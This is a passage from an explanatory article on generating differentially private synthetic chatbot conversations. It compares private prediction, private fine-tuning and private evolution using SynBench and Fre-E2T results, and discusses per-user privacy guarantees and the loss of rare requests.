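Here is how ε grows if c/τ is 0.1 and δ is one in a million:

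| Text generated from the same examples | ε |
|---|---|
| 45 words, or one short conversation | 3.8 |
| 450 words | 13 |
| 4,500 words | 58 |

A company can avoid this growth by using a separate group of examples for each synthetic conversation. Each example then affects only one conversation, and its ε stays at 3.8. But the groups have to be large. With ten copies of the model, a word that every copy scores high can be at most e² ≈ 7 times as likely to be chosen as a word that every copy scores low, which is far too small a difference with 50,000 words to choose from. With 100 copies, the limit is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. With 100 copies and one example per copy, a collection of 5,000 conversations would yield only about 50 synthetic ones.

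Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *SYNBENCH* with about 5,000 patients' posts about drug side effects. They used a version of private prediction by Kareem Amin and colleagues, which predicts each word both with and without private examples. It saves privacy budget by using the prediction made without them whenever the two are close enough. The published settings gave incoherent text. Making the sampling less random made the text coherent, but about 90% of the words then had to come from the private predictions, and the budget ran out before the method produced enough text to represent the whole dataset.

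*How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), is more favourable. It reports that Amin and colleagues scaled private prediction to thousands of examples, where an earlier method had produced about a dozen. The two accounts are compatible because a larger private collection allows more groups. A chatbot company with millions of conversations might do much better than Sun and colleagues, though it would still produce far fewer conversations than it put in.

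### When the guarantee covers a person

Ponomareva and colleagues note that most papers on synthetic text don't discuss the unit of privacy, which suggests that their guarantees cover one example. For ε to cover everything Marta wrote, the company has to do more:

- **Label the users reliably.** If Marta has two accounts, the software will treat her as two people.
- **Limit or count her conversations.** The company can keep one conversation per user, or keep several and calculate the guarantee for all of them together.
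- **Check how the training software divides text.** Such software often cuts long texts into pieces or packs short ones together. The limit in private fine-tuning applies to each resulting example, so this can change what the guarantee protects.
- **Keep her influence on each word within one limit.** In private prediction, if three copies of the model in one group each hold one of Marta's conversations, she can shift a score three times as far. Her ε for a 45-word text rises from 3.8 to 12.6.

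Even then, a secret that appears in several users' conversations, such as a confidential memo, gets weaker protection, for the same reason as the manager whom four pharmacists complained about.

### How useful the synthetic text is

The guide also covers private evolution, which needs even less access to the model. A language model writes candidate texts, and each private text counts as a vote for the candidate most like it. The software adds noise to the vote counts, and the model writes variations on the winners. This repeats for several rounds.

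| Method | What it needs from the model | What makes ε grow |
|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning | Its internal weights | Training steps |
| Private prediction | A score for every possible next word | Words generated |
| Private evolution | Only the text it writes | Rounds of voting |

Ponomareva and colleagues think private fine-tuning produces the best quality of these methods, given enough private data and computing power. They warn that private prediction and private evolution may be harder to adapt to data where each user has several texts.

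Sun and colleagues found no such clear winner. Their benchmark, SynBench, covers nine collections of medical, financial and legal text. For each, they trained classifiers on synthetic text and tested them on real text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for one classifier per collection, with synthetic text from a small Llama model.

| Collection | Real text | Always guessing the commonest label | Fine-tuning, no DP | Private fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Private evolution, ε = 4 |
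|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about drug side effects | 82 | 42 | 71 | 43 | 61 |
| Cancer research sentences | 74 | 9 | 53 | 17 | 8 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 76 | 53 | 71 | 64 | 65 |
| Financial tweets | 84 | 66 | 83 | 69 | 67 |

Fine-tuning without DP reduced quality moderately, and adding DP removed most of what remained. On one legal collection, no method with DP did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. Two other methods did best on some collections, including the cancer sentences, where they reached about 30. Neither a larger ε within the tested range of 0.5 to 4 nor a larger model reliably helped.

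These results may be too pessimistic for chat logs. The collections held between 620 and about 10,000 texts, and the noise matters less as the number of texts grows. The guide's more favourable view of private fine-tuning assumes plenty of data, which a large chatbot company would have.

The results may be too optimistic because the Llama model had probably seen some of the "private" texts in its original training. Sun and colleagues estimated an overlap of 9.5% for the posts about side effects, where private evolution did unusually well. They also ran a controlled test with OLMo-2, whose training data is public, comparing private texts it had seen in training with ones it had not. The texts it had seen gave better synthetic data, but the classifiers recovered at most 3.4 percentage points more of the gain that real data gives over guessing.

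The overlap also matters for privacy, because ε covers only what the private fine-tuning adds. If a company generates synthetic conversations with a model it had already trained on Marta's chats without DP, the guarantee doesn't cover what the model learned from them in that earlier training.

Sun and colleagues also attacked the synthetic text directly by trying to tell whether an unusual record had been in the private data. Without DP, their attack reached an AUC of 0.82 on one set of financial news, where guessing gives 0.5. With DP, the AUC on the posts about side effects ranged from 0.39 to 0.58. They report measurable signs of membership even at an ε of 0.5, but each figure comes from about 100 trials, so chance could typically move it by 0.06. The results are much stronger evidence that DP stopped most of the attack than that some of it still worked.

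### Tests on chat data

None of SynBench's collections contains chatbot conversations. Few results published in 2026 seem to cover DP generation of multi-turn chats, so the quality of such data is still unknown.

The closest result is for single texts. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested Fre-E2T on four collections, including LMSYS-Chat. The method groups texts with similar embeddings, drops the small groups, and calculates a noisy average embedding for each remaining group. A model then turns each average into text, and GPT-2, a small and old language model, writes variations.

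At an ε of 4 on LMSYS-Chat, 96% of Fre-E2T's synthetic texts were close in meaning to a common real text, and 82% of the common real texts were close to a synthetic one. Private evolution scored 92% and 80%. Before GPT-2 wrote its variations, only 31% of Fre-E2T's texts were close to a real one. GPT-2 never saw the users' texts, so the rise to 96% suggests that the measure partly reflects how ordinary the writing sounds.

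A harder test used Yelp reviews, where a classifier predicted each review's star rating out of five. It was right 63% of the time after training on real reviews, 49% with private evolution at an ε of 4, and at most 35% with Fre-E2T. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Bao and colleagues designed Fre-E2T so that no company needs to collect the raw text. Each user's device does the first steps, and two servers that don't share information combine the results. This would help little with an ordinary chatbot, whose operator needs the messages to answer them. It could be useful for chatbots that run on people's own devices.

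The method also assumes one text per user. A real chat is a sequence of turns, in which a user might get a poor answer, rephrase the question and then give up. Bao and colleagues did not test whether synthetic text can reproduce such sequences, although researchers studying chatbots often want to see them.

### What synthetic conversations leave out

Differential privacy has to suppress rare requests. Suppose only Marta has ever asked a chatbot about a particular fault in her cornet, and the model would never generate such a question without her data. The question can then appear in the release with a probability of at most δ, here one in a million. If ten users have asked it and the per-user ε is 1, the limit rises to 1.3%. With fifteen users there is no limit, although a real system may still leave the question out.

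Fre-E2T also deliberately removes rare texts. In the main tests, Bao and colleagues treated a text as rare if fewer than 100 others, out of roughly a million, were close to it in meaning. They removed these texts because ordinary DP can still produce a text that happens to resemble someone's unusual message. That text reveals almost nothing about the person, but they might reasonably feel exposed by it. The 82% figure for LMSYS-Chat counts only the common texts, so it does not measure how much of the full collection survived.

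This is a serious loss for safety research. A company looking for unusual failures in its chatbot would find mainly common ones, and a dangerous request that only five people made would probably be missing.

The common material also becomes more uniform. Mori and colleagues point out that private prediction tends to capture the average features of its examples and lose the specific facts. Their method sorts documents by topic first, so each average covers a narrower subject. Bao and colleagues found that synthetic Yelp reviews from the same group repeated each other's wording much more than real reviews did.

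Some of this flattening comes from the language model rather than from DP. Wang and colleagues generated conversations about mental health without DP and found that emotions varied less in them than in real counselling sessions.

Long individual histories are the hardest thing to preserve with these methods. A privacy guarantee for a whole person usually requires a cap on how many conversations each user contributes, and the methods tested so far generate separate texts that don't belong to any continuing person. A researcher could learn what people ask about night shifts, but not whether someone like Marta relies on the chatbot more after a year of working nights. That study would need the links between her messages, which would also let someone identify her.
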